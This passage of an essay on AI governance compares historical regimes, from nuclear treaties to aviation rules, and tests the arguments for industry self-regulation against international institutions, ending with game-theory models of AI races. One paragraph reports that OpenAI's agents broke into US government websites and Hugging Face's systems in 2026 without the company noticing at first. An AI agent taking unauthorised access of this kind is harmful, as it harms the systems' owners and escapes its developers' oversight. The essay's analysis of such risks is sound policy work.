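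Nobody yet knows how to write a good test, so Finke recommends limiting training first and agreeing on the test later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and serious harm to society. If governments could not agree by then, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. The proposal draws on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first promised to do research and agreed on limits two years later. Finke reverses that order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

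A country could also leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened it. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly buys enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members who gave notice when construction started could be free to respond by the time it finished. The notice period would be too long if the outsider built in secret or rented an existing data centre.

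Finke's plan would probably be easier to sign than MIRI's, because a government would know it was not giving up more powerful AI for good. But a government that wanted to resume could do so after the five years simply by refusing every proposed condition and any extension. The MIRI researchers would keep the limits until scientists had solved a series of safety problems over several years and agreed on how to make superintelligence safe. That protects against an early restart, but a government that expects to wait for decades has more reason to stay out or cheat.

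A long notice period gives other countries time to respond when a member leaves, but it also exposes members to an outsider who is catching up. Finke would drop the right to leave if no outsider could build frontier AI, and points to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and bound its members for about 14 years. Japan gave notice in 1934, as soon as it usefully could, and the limits ended for every member two years later.

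## What the historical cases have in common, and how far AI resembles them

The table lists answers to the six questions for eight arrangements that came into effect. It leaves out the Baruch Plan because no state ever had to comply with it.

| Case | Who knew enough to write the rule? | Gain from breaking it | Coverage | How could others see a breach? | What followed a breach? | Who had a say? |
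|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA research | The researchers | A few months' lead | Nearly all laboratories, some by choice | Colleagues, journals, safety committees | Lost standing, or a lost grant | Invited scientists, later some city residents |
| Screening of DNA orders | The suppliers | Lower costs, faster delivery | About 80% of capacity, by the industry's estimate | Only by placing test orders | Usually nothing | Leading suppliers |
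| US nuclear power stations | The operators | Savings on staff and training | Every US operator | Peer inspections and the regulator's own | Pressure from peers and insurers, then closure | Operators and the regulator |
| Responsible Care | The manufacturers | Savings on pollution control | About a third of the plants in a 1990 sample | Companies' own reports, later certificates | No expulsions in over ten years | Member companies |
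| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Government scientists | A nuclear weapon | Nearly every state, on unequal terms | Inspections, mostly of declared sites | Referral to the Security Council, sometimes sanctions | Governments |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Governments | A secret weapon | Most states | Defectors and spies | Private pressure | Governments |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Governments and chemical companies | A secret weapon | All but four states | Inspections of declared plants, inquiries after attacks | Lost votes, and sanctions by individual states | Governments and the industry |
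| Civil aviation | Manufacturers and regulators | Faster approval, less retraining | 193 states | Crashes, accident inquiries, audits | Grounding, or limits on access to a market | Governments |

### When self-regulation worked

Self-regulation worked best where one member's failure could hurt all the others and a public authority could punish the member responsible. Both were true of US nuclear operators. Chemical manufacturers also shared a reputation, but they risked little by ignoring the codes of Responsible Care, their association's program. The program survived without clearly reducing its members' pollution, so a scheme's survival is a poor measure of its success.

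The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA fits this pattern worst, because laboratories observed it even though nobody could punish a breach. But it covered only two types of experiment, and scientists expected it to be short. Members of Responsible Care also seem to have had fewer accidents without any threat of expulsion, but accidents were expensive for the companies. Rules apparently need an enforcer when they are burdensome and have no end date, but not otherwise.

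Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, a historical essay on lessons for AI, goes further and argues that self-policing by experts is never enough. For example, in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing discoveries about nuclear fission, and some journals held papers back. Soviet physicists noticed the gap, took it as confirmation that a bomb might be possible, and pressed Moscow harder to take it seriously. The essay also notes that the citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked under the threat of a complete ban on recombinant DNA research if it could not agree on rules. The city later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so strict local rules did not drive the research away.

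### When treaties worked

Treaties constrained states most where others could detect a breach. In negotiations over the 1963 nuclear test ban, on-site inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Early that year the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on lessons from arms control for designing limits on AI. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed did not cover underground tests.

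North Korea fits the pattern worst. Inspectors found in 1992 that its nuclear declaration was false, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Syria also kept using chemical weapons after investigators had confirmed the attacks. Detection helped only when somebody was able and willing to punish the offender. Aviation has an advantage because the United States can restrict another country's airlines on its own and with little harm to itself, whereas any of five governments can veto a penalty in the Security Council.

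Most of these treaties also banned weapons that most of their members did not much want. The limits on American and Soviet missiles are an exception, since both governments valued those missiles.

### Private expertise and public force

Several of the more successful systems combined the knowledge of the people doing the work with the power of a government. Scientists drafted the safety rules for recombinant DNA, and the National Institutes of Health made them a condition of its grants. Chemical companies tested the inspections that governments then made compulsory.

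The Boeing 737 MAX case fits the pattern least well, because the Federal Aviation Administration had legal power and help from Boeing's engineers but still approved a dangerous design. A regulator therefore also needs information that the company does not control, such as the complaint engineers made about the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

Ansari reaches a similar view of AI through a different argument, rating industry self-regulation the weakest of four ways to govern the computation that runs AI models. Ansari argues that a certificate means little if only the companies being checked set the standard. But the low rating follows partly from Ansari's definition of self-regulation, which excludes industry bodies with independent auditors or accredited laboratories.

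### How much eight cases can prove

Even if each of the six questions had only two possible answers, there would be 64 combinations, and eight cases can cover at most eight. The cases also differ in many ways, and nobody can rerun history with only one factor changed.

The cases are also a biased sample. They are famous, often because something went badly wrong or because someone has already proposed them as models for AI. Less dramatic agreements get little attention. Countries founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865 because telegraph lines crossed borders, according to RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, and most later technologies also brought calls for international rules.

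The cases are also not independent. The World Association of Nuclear Operators borrowed its methods from the American Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and the negotiators of the verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Luck also affects how the cases are judged, since one nuclear war would have changed everybody's opinion of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The patterns are best used as warnings about what a plan may lack, and can't be used to estimate how likely it is to work.

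### Six features of AI

#### Private developers

Companies build frontier AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States put all fissionable material under government ownership, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND. This makes the Non-Proliferation Treaty less relevant to AI and the Chemical Weapons Convention more so, because the chemical treaty relies on governments to police private factories.

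The nuclear operators' institute also becomes more relevant. There are few frontier developers, and Trout argues that they share an interest in avoiding an "AI Three Mile Island" that would turn the public against all of them. However, AI developers compete for customers, which most nuclear operators did not do when they founded their institute.

Governments are competing too. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. None of the eight arrangements had to slow both kinds of race at once.

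#### Models that can be copied

Reactors, fuel and centrifuges are hard to move across a border secretly, as an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out, but an AI model's weights can be copied like any other file. The closest precedent is encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. For about two decades the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted exports. Vermeer concludes that the controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined foreign users got it anyway. There is some evidence that American software companies lost sales. The weak versions made for export also left security flaws, and as late as 2023 researchers found related flaws in radio systems used by emergency services.

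Aviation is a less useful comparison for AI models whose weights are public, because anyone can copy them. Regulators could ground the 737 MAX after two crashes, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Screening DNA orders is a better comparison, because the supplier has to stop a dangerous order before shipping it. The aviation comparison fits better when a company keeps the weights on its own computers, because it can still withdraw the model.

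#### Scarce chips

Advanced chips are the part of AI that most resembles uranium, and they make nuclear safeguards a more relevant precedent. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 commentary, disputes the comparison. It cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China and predicts that Chinese companies will eventually learn to make better chips. These are good reasons to doubt that chip controls could work forever. But controls on nuclear equipment were also evaded, and they still made a bomb slower and more expensive to build.

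Daley places AI data centres between missile silos and fermenters. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from a distance, while a fermenter may hold beer, a vaccine or a biological weapon. A large data centre is visible, like a silo, but the same chips may serve a commercial product and a military programme, so an inspector who checks how their owner uses them may learn other secrets. Nuclear safeguards are therefore a reasonable guide to counting the chips, but the failed talks on biological inspections may be a better guide to checking how they are used.

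#### The speed of change

Slow negotiations are a poor model for AI. By Daley's account, scientists worked for two decades on ways to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspections after half a century. The recombinant DNA guidelines and international aviation standards are more relevant because officials could change them without a new treaty.

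Fast rules also face the Collingridge dilemma, which Vermeer illustrates with the internet. Engineers can easily change a new technology but cannot foresee its effects, and once the effects are clear, changing it is expensive. Some officials judged Boeing's flight-control software by an early version, which Boeing later changed. AI developers also change their models after testing them.

#### Disagreement about the danger

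After Hiroshima, nobody doubted what a nuclear weapon could do. The biologists of 1974 were less certain about the risks of their research, but most agreed that they deserved attention. AI researchers disagree about whether their technology could cause a catastrophe at all, which makes both cases less relevant to AI.

Vermeer describes a closer match in the editing of human embryos, which makes changes that a person's descendants inherit. Scientists called for a moratorium soon after the precise new editing method CRISPR appeared, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from embryos he had edited. Other researchers had known and had not stopped him, though a court later sent him to prison for three years. Scientists then called for a moratorium again, but other leading scientists objected, partly because the dispute now concerned ethics as well as safety. A 2023 call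 for a pause in AI development also failed, and Vermeer notes that even many of its signatories ignored it.

Vermeer thought in 2024 that an alarming incident might change this. The break-ins of 2026 have partly tested that idea. Developers paused some work, but the US government still preferred voluntary rules. The incidents were far less terrible than Hiroshima, and even Hiroshima did not lead to agreement on the Baruch Plan.

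#### Commercial value

Chemical companies could support a ban on chemical weapons because they sold almost none. A limit on frontier AI would restrict the developers' main product, so the chemical treaty is a less hopeful precedent for AI. The drug companies that opposed biological inspections are a better guide to how AI developers might behave, as are the manufacturers that joined Responsible Care and kept polluting. Vermeer concludes from the encryption case that governments should avoid policies that set national security against economic strength.

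Large profits do not rule out strict safety rules, as aviation shows, but there the people most at risk are also the customers.

### The dispute over historical analogies

Critics doubt that history offers much of a model for AI, because AI differs in some important way from every case. Hatz (2025) tested this objection in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* by reviewing 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works fall into four problem areas.

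- *The early years of a powerful technology.* Toby Ord, for example, points out that Soviet spies got into the American bomb project. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety research in the hope of keeping a lead secret.
- *Security and strategy.* Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear deterrence to AI. In their proposal, a country would hesitate to seek dominance through AI because its rivals could attack its data centres.
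- *International institutions and agreements.* Many writers propose an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Most studies of the idea also stress its limits, including the agency's trouble with enforcement.
- *Safety regulation within a country.* Some writers would adopt the nuclear industry's principle that an operator must show in advance that the risk is below a set limit. Hatz finds this group fairly optimistic.

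The criticisms Hatz collects mostly concern the features discussed above. Critics also argue that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance. Nuclear history gives researchers precise terms for describing rivalry, such as deterrence and stability. Its failed plans serve as warnings, which are often informative because nuclear technology and AI differ. The history also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered putting dangerous nuclear work under international ownership.

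This is a better reason to study nuclear history than to copy nuclear institutions. The 43 works are also likely to favour the analogy, because Hatz left out any that discussed it but didn't examine a nuclear case in enough depth or didn't make recommendations for AI. Daley usefully borrows arms control's methods for thinking about inspection but not its strategic assumptions. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that neither could win, and a government that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly doesn't have that reason for restraint.

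AI Frontiers rejects the nuclear framework more completely and recommends bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. One of its arguments is that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. If that is right, the case for a nuclear-style agreement is weaker, but such an agreement would also be easier to run, because a small breach would bring only a small gain and inspectors could miss a few without serious consequences. AI Frontiers allows that superintelligence might be an exception.

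*Today’s AI Threat*, a paper from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, warns that likening AI to a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It proposes nuclear winter, the slower damage to the climate that could follow a nuclear war, as a better comparison.

#### The Human Genome Project

Lilian Coral argues in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2024) that comparing AI to nuclear technology has encouraged countries to hoard AI. She prefers the Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA between 1990 and 2003 with public money and laboratories in six countries, including China. Its members agreed to publish their data within 24 hours, and the American programme set aside up to 5% of its budget to study ethical, legal and social questions. Coral wants a similar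 project to build an open AI model for public use.

The genome project is a good precedent for sharing the benefits of research but a much weaker one for restraint, because its central rule was to publish quickly and nobody had to stop doing anything profitable. Rules for a dangerous AI model may need to prevent publication. Coral calls the work of the private company Celera complementary to the public project, but the two were rivals, and Celera planned to charge for access to its data. Coral concedes that AI has no natural end point like a finished genome map, and that companies have already released much of the technology.

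#### Choosing a model to suit the technology

Vermeer avoids picking one winner and compares four technologies by the features that made them easier or harder to govern.

| | Serious safety or security risk | Both civilian and military uses | Expensive to enter | Physical parts that governments can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
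| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The last row describes biotechnology policy at the time of the Asilomar conference. Its entry on military uses is doubtful even for that period, since governments were already banning biological weapons.

Vermeer then matches these cases to three possible futures. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency may be suitable. If the risks are small, governments could leave most decisions to engineers and companies, as the United States did with the internet. That approach has drawbacks for governments even when it works. The engineers who set internet standards, for example, once refused an American request to make lawful surveillance easier. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer thinks shared norms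 like those biologists developed would probably work better than aggressive controls like those on encryption.

An AI capability could go from expensive to cheap to develop within a few years. At the rate of improvement that the draft treaty on superintelligence assumes, training that takes 10,000 advanced chips today would take about 14 in six years. Inspectors could easily find 10,000 chips but would have little chance of finding 14.

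## The arguments for each approach, premise by premise

Past cases can show what a plan may lack, but people on both sides also rely on claims about AI that no past case can settle. Taking those claims one at a time helps separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about goals.

The argument for self-regulation has four premises.

1. Developers know more about their AI systems than anybody else does.
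2. They can change their rules faster than a legislature or a treaty body can.
3. An unsafe product costs its developer customers and trust, so developers have good reason to be careful.
4. Binding rules made this early would fix mistakes in place or protect the leading companies from newcomers.

Developers should therefore write and police the rules, at least for now.

The argument for international institutions also has four.

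1. Competition wears down voluntary restraint.
2. The harm crosses borders, so national rules leave gaps.
3. Only states can compel those who would never agree to a rule.
4. People exposed to a danger should have a say in how others control it.

States should therefore agree on binding rules and set up a body to apply them.

Six of the eight premises are mostly factual claims. The premise about the right to a say is a value judgment, so no discovery about AI could refute it. The warning about early rules also depends partly on a value judgment, about how bad losing useful AI is compared with suffering an accident.

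Few people accept one whole list and reject the other. Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, welcomes the companies' voluntary commitment as a path towards a common standard, which comes close to the case for self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that governments are slow but wants them to pass laws. David Sacks and Andrew Ferguson, both of the Trump administration, fear rules that protect the leading companies and distrust agreements among those companies for the same reason.

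### Testing the case for self-regulation

#### Developers know most

Governments know much less than developers. Delo reports that the main US agency for testing AI has a yearly budget of $15 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025. In China, many of the people with the most technical knowledge work at private research institutes, which have no right to demand access to a company's most advanced models.

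But this ignorance is partly a political choice. Britain's AI Security Institute has an annual budget of almost $90 million, about six times the American agency's, though British developers released only one notable model. A government that wanted to know more could hire more experts and require companies to give them access.

Developers' knowledge has gaps as well. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026, and that the company did not notice at first. An outside inspector might have missed this too, but Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out.

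It is true that developers know the most about their systems, and this is a good reason to let them help write the rules, as chemical manufacturers did for weapons inspections. But it is not a good enough reason to let them alone decide whether they have complied. Boeing knew more than anybody about the software on the 737 MAX, and that software still contributed to two fatal crashes.

#### Developers can change their rules faster

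In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He points out that in only four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

American legislation has moved much more slowly. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed compulsory audits, incident reports and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none of these proposals had become law by late November 2026, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Illinois will require yearly independent audits, but only from 2028.

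Amodei nonetheless reaches the opposite conclusion to supporters of self-regulation. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), a summary of his essay, reports that he thinks regulation is about a year behind the technology and wants it to catch up. He proposes compulsory third-party testing, modelled on aviation, and a government power to block unsafe releases.

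Companies can also loosen their rules quickly, as Anthropic has done. Defenders of self-regulation can fairly answer that a company should be able to correct a bad rule. But unless the company has to justify the change to someone, outsiders can't tell whether it is fixing a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

Some public rules, such as those for stockbrokers and international aviation, can also change quickly, so the premise is strongest against treaties that need every member's consent to change.

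#### Unsafe products cost their makers

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is the best-known supporter of this premise. He is probably right about ordinary defects, because customers notice when a model deletes their files and can switch to another.

Investors' reaction to rarer and larger dangers is less reassuring. Anthropic acknowledged risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and powerful systems escaping human control in its prospectus, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that investors still bought $81.3 billion of its shares on 19 November, in the largest stock market listing in history. Some may have thought the dangers unlikely, or trusted Anthropic to manage them better than its rivals would.

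Shareholders would also bear only part of the losses from a catastrophe. If an accident did $10 trillion of damage, the owners of a company worth $1.4 trillion, roughly Anthropic's expected value at its listing, could lose at most 14% of that amount, even if a court took everything the company had. Other people would bear the rest. Market pressure is therefore weakest for the accidents that people most want to prevent, and stricter liability would help mainly with smaller ones.

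#### Early rules would fix mistakes or favour incumbents

The rules for recombinant DNA illustrate the first worry. The National Institutes of Health began with strict guidelines and eased them repeatedly as biologists learned more. If Congress had written the original guidelines into law, each change might have required new legislation.

Waiting carries a similar risk, however, because a developer's mistake can become as hard to undo as a legislator's once people depend on the technology. A legislature can also give a law an expiry date or let an agency adjust the details.

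The second worry is that fixed costs weigh most on small companies. An audit that costs $10 million a year would be trivial for OpenAI but would ruin a start-up that has raised $20 million. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, and California imposes its strictest duties only on the largest. Leading companies that write voluntary standards together can also choose ones that newcomers cannot afford. The worry is therefore about who writes the rules, and it applies to private rules as much as to public ones.

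### Testing the case for international institutions

#### Competition wears down restraint

Most of the evidence on AI races comes from theory or from a few famous companies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. After five rounds, every further round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players didn't know when the race would end.

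The results did not support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Further exploration of the data showed that players responded mainly to their rival. When a player was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe choice by the rival raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by 80–90%. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for this was weaker.

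Researchers who look for patterns after their predictions have failed can easily find some by chance, so the experiment needs repeating. The players also weren't running companies, and their choices couldn't hurt anybody outside the game. If the result holds, it helps both sides, because it suggests that one developer's haste spreads to others and that visible care may too. It also weakens the case for relying on a developer's fear of its own losses, since raising the risk of loss from 60% to 90% made no clear difference.

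Anthropic has since provided some of the best evidence against the premise. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News reports that no incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from building capabilities to safety and related work. The company had already sold its shares, so the delay was not simply meant to protect an upcoming sale.

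But Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects had continued, which would recover some of the lost time. He also said that the "only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law". A developer can evidently accept a six-week delay, though none has yet accepted a delay of a year.

How much restraint developers can show under competition also depends on what they keep if they lose the race. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most existing models of AI races assume that the winner takes everything. If several developers can prosper side by side, each has less to fear from falling behind, and their restraint should last longer.

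#### The harm crosses borders

Hardly anyone disputes the first half of this premise. The National, a newspaper based in the United Arab Emirates, argues that both the benefits and the risks of AI will cross borders, and that countries should turn their recent declarations into coherent rules.

A serious objection to the second half is that most of the leading developers are American, so a single US law would cover much of the frontier without a treaty. The EU can also regulate foreign companies that want to sell to Europeans. On this view, US and EU law would mainly leave out China, whose models are some months behind.

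As with screening DNA orders, covering most developers gives little reassurance if a single careless one could cause a catastrophe. An American law would also give other countries no protection they could insist on, because Congress could repeal it at any time.

#### Only states can compel outsiders

Private companies can put some pressure on developers outside a self-regulation scheme. An insurer can refuse to cover a careless developer, and a chip maker can refuse to supply one. But a company that turns away customers loses business to rivals that accept them, and competition law restricts boycotts organised by several companies. This pressure is therefore hard to sustain unless a government requires it.

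The larger weakness is that states can compel companies in their territory but often cannot compel each other. North Korea built nuclear weapons although nearly every government opposed it. A treaty extends a rule only as far as its members are willing to enforce it, so the premise is true of companies but much less true of great powers.

#### People exposed to the danger should have a say

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, has argued for this on behalf of small states. Görgen complains that governments of the Global South are only watching while the United States turns companies' self-regulation into official policy. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, also wants AI companies to make decisions in the public interest, though national regulation might satisfy him.

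Rost tries to measure how well present arrangements respect the principle. One of his tests is *legitimacy*, whether those in charge justify their decisions with reasons that the people affected could accept. Another is *non-domination*, whether those people can challenge a decision, so that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in their lives. He judges that AI companies' voluntary commitments fail both tests. He rates nuclear inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty as adequate on legitimacy but strained on non-domination, because five states keep weapons that the others have given up. He seems right to rate the inspections higher, since a government outside the five can at least vote and complain.

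One objection is that people routinely endanger others without asking, as drivers do with pedestrians. The usual answer is that pedestrians help to choose the government that sets the speed limit, and can claim compensation if a car hits them. But people in Barbados can't vote in California, and nobody can compensate the victims of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone.

Having a say is also different from having a veto, and it need not lead to stricter rules. Patients waiting for a treatment that AI might discover have a stake in faster progress. When the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, let a board of citizens decide on recombinant DNA research, the board allowed it.

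### Four objections to a global authority

**It could abuse its power.** Nobody could escape a bad world government, whereas people can sometimes flee a bad national one, and a company that mistreats people faces competitors and courts. Amodei shares some of this fear. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes him as treating the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of tyranny.

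But an international body need not have such power. The International Atomic Energy Agency measures and reports but has no police, and the International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments and publishes their scores. Bodies this weak are fairly safe but easy to defy. The objection about concentrated power becomes more serious as an authority gains more force to stop a great power. Leaving the rules to companies also risks concentrating power, because a developer that controlled a far superior AI might answer to nobody. Which danger seems worse depends largely on how soon a person expects such an AI.

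**States would cheat.** The Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme while belonging to the treaty that banned it. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI models in use and judged none of them adequate against a highly capable state. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful, and argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules for developing and deploying frontier AI can take forms that outsiders can verify and audit. Both views can be correct, because an audit may work on a company whose government wants it to comply but fail if the government is helping the company hide violations.

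This is a good reason not to rely only on a treaty. But it isn't an argument for self-regulation, because a company's promise does nothing to stop a secret government project.

**Governments are racing too.** An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, argues that if AI is as dangerous as its makers say, competition between great powers is reckless and international cooperation is the only adequate response. This is a reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't show why the US and China would sign one. According to The Decoder, Amodei thinks of cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that uses export controls against autocracies. Such an alliance would not end the race with China.

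Rival states sometimes agree to limit an arms race, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missiles in 1972. Rivalry can also undermine self-regulation, because a government determined to win can press its companies to drop their restraint, and it has more ways of pressing them than their customers do.

**Strong states would write the rules.** They usually have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty favours five countries, and the draft treaty on superintelligence would put two in charge. But weaker states got something in return for joining the nuclear treaty. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six American companies set their own standards, and other countries have nothing to bargain with. The objection is a reason to give small states more votes in an international institution, but it is hard to use in defence of self-regulation, where they have no vote.

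### Do voluntary norms lead to law or prevent it?

Some people who prefer binding rules still welcome voluntary ones because they can become the basis for later laws. California's law supports this view, because it requires large developers to publish safety policies, a practice that companies invented. Others suspect that companies adopt modest rules to prevent legislation.

The best-known economic treatment of this suspicion is *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), which studies pollution. It treats politics as a market that the public can enter at a cost. Companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public sees what they have done and decides whether to campaign for a law. If it does, both sides lobby, and the government sets a rule.

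Suppose a law would cut pollution by an amount worth $10 million to the public, but people would have to spend $4 million on organising and lobbying to get it. Their net gain would be $6 million. If companies first make a voluntary cut worth slightly more than $6 million, people do better by not campaigning for the law.

What companies do depends on the cost of campaigning. If a campaign cost $11 million, it would not be worthwhile, so companies could safely do nothing. If it cost $1 million, companies would have to offer more than $9 million and might prefer to fight the law. Voluntary action is therefore most likely when the threat of a law is real but not overwhelming.

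The evidence comes from 17 toxic chemicals that American factories released. No regulation limited these releases, yet they fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. In a draft of their study, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) found that releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. They used membership as a sign of how likely a law was, and adjusted for the possibility that pollution leads people to join such groups. Conservationists may also have influenced companies in other ways, such as by threatening boycotts, so the result does not prove that fear of a law was the cause.

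#### Is the public worse off?

Maxwell and colleagues conclude that everybody can benefit when companies pre-empt a law by offering voluntary measures. Companies avoid a stricter rule, and the public avoids an expensive campaign. Since people remain free to campaign, they will accept the offer only if it leaves them at least as well off as campaigning would. But this conclusion holds only under certain conditions, which are a poor fit for AI.

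- *The voluntary step has to be binding.* A factory that has installed cleaner equipment will probably go on using it. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause within three years.
- *People have to see what companies have done.* Outsiders could not tell which signatories of the 2023 White House commitments protected their models from theft.
- *Those at risk have to be able to threaten a law.* People outside the United States can do little to make Congress act.

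People may also accept modest self-regulation in place of strict law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) described voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company took part, and an earlier draft (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz 2017) reported it only when nearly all did. The experiments measured opinions about the environment, so they don't show that legislators would drop a bill on AI, but they suggest that an accord signed by every developer would be both more useful and more likely to prevent a law than one signed by six.

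Self-regulation can also backfire on companies. Lyon and Maxwell (2016) point out in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that if self-regulation fails to prevent a law, regulators may demand more from the companies that have shown they can do more. A developer with excellent safeguards may therefore hesitate to advertise them.

For AI, delay may matter most. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, find in their model that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A few years' delay may be worth those savings in an industry that changes slowly, but it is a much bigger drawback if AI models are changing every few months.

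The record so far is mixed. The Trump administration has used voluntary commitments in place of federal law, while California, New York and Illinois have legislated anyway. Two months after Anthropic signed the White House accord, Amodei called for federal legislation, which suggests the company did not sign only to avoid a law, though he may prefer one it could easily satisfy. Voluntary norms seem most likely to become law where legislators were already prepared to act, as in California.

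### Can penalties make developers too careful?

Opponents of binding rules also fear that penalties would stop useful work along with dangerous work. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) shows when this would happen in a simple model of an AI race.

Two developers compete for a prize, *B*, that takes *W* steps to reach on average. A careful developer moves at speed 1 and pays a small cost for its precautions. A risk-taker pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, *s*. The faster developer wins the prize, and developers moving at the same speed share it. But a risk-taker has a chance *p* of a disaster that destroys all its gains. The prize is so large that income earned along the way hardly matters.

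To find out what is best for the two developers together, compare their earnings per round. If both are careful, each earns *B*/2*W*. If both take risks, they finish *s* times sooner but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*, so each earns *s*(1 − *p*)*B*/2*W*. Taking risks is better for both if *s*(1 − *p*) > 1, or

*p* < 1 − 1/*s*.

What developers actually do is a different matter. Han and colleagues assume that they copy whoever is doing better. In a large group, a strategy then tends to spread if it earns more against an even mix of careful and risk-taking rivals. A careful developer earns *B*/2*W* against a careful rival and almost nothing against a risk-taker. A risk-taker earns *s*(1 − *p*)*B*/*W* against a careful rival and half of that against another risk-taker. Adding these up, risk-taking spreads if 3*s*(1 − *p*) > 1, or

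*p* < 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If a risk-taker is one and a half times as fast as a careful developer, the two formulas give three ranges.

| Chance of disaster | Better for the two developers | What they tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Take risks | Take risks |
| 33% to 78% | Be careful | Take risks |
| Above 78% | Be careful | Be careful |

Only the middle range needs a rule. Han and colleagues found that heavy penalties on all risk-taking also made developers careful in the lowest range, where caution left both worse off. For example, a penalty that cuts a risk-taker's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 makes the risk-taker slower than a careful rival, however small the danger. A regulator could avoid this by punishing risk-taking only in the middle range, but it would have to know the chance of a disaster in advance, which it usually doesn't with a new technology.

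#### Promises with penalties

One proposal is to let developers promise each other to be careful and to punish only those who break the promise. Any developer may refuse to promise and take risks openly.

In the model, this gave good results in all three ranges. When the danger was low, developers refused to promise and took risks. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful developers made the promise, kept it, punished cheats and raced against anyone who would not promise. Refusing brought no advantage because a developer that refused never faced a careful rival it could overtake. At higher levels of danger, most developers were careful without any promise. But if punishment was weak or greatly harmed the developer imposing it, some made the promise and then cheated.

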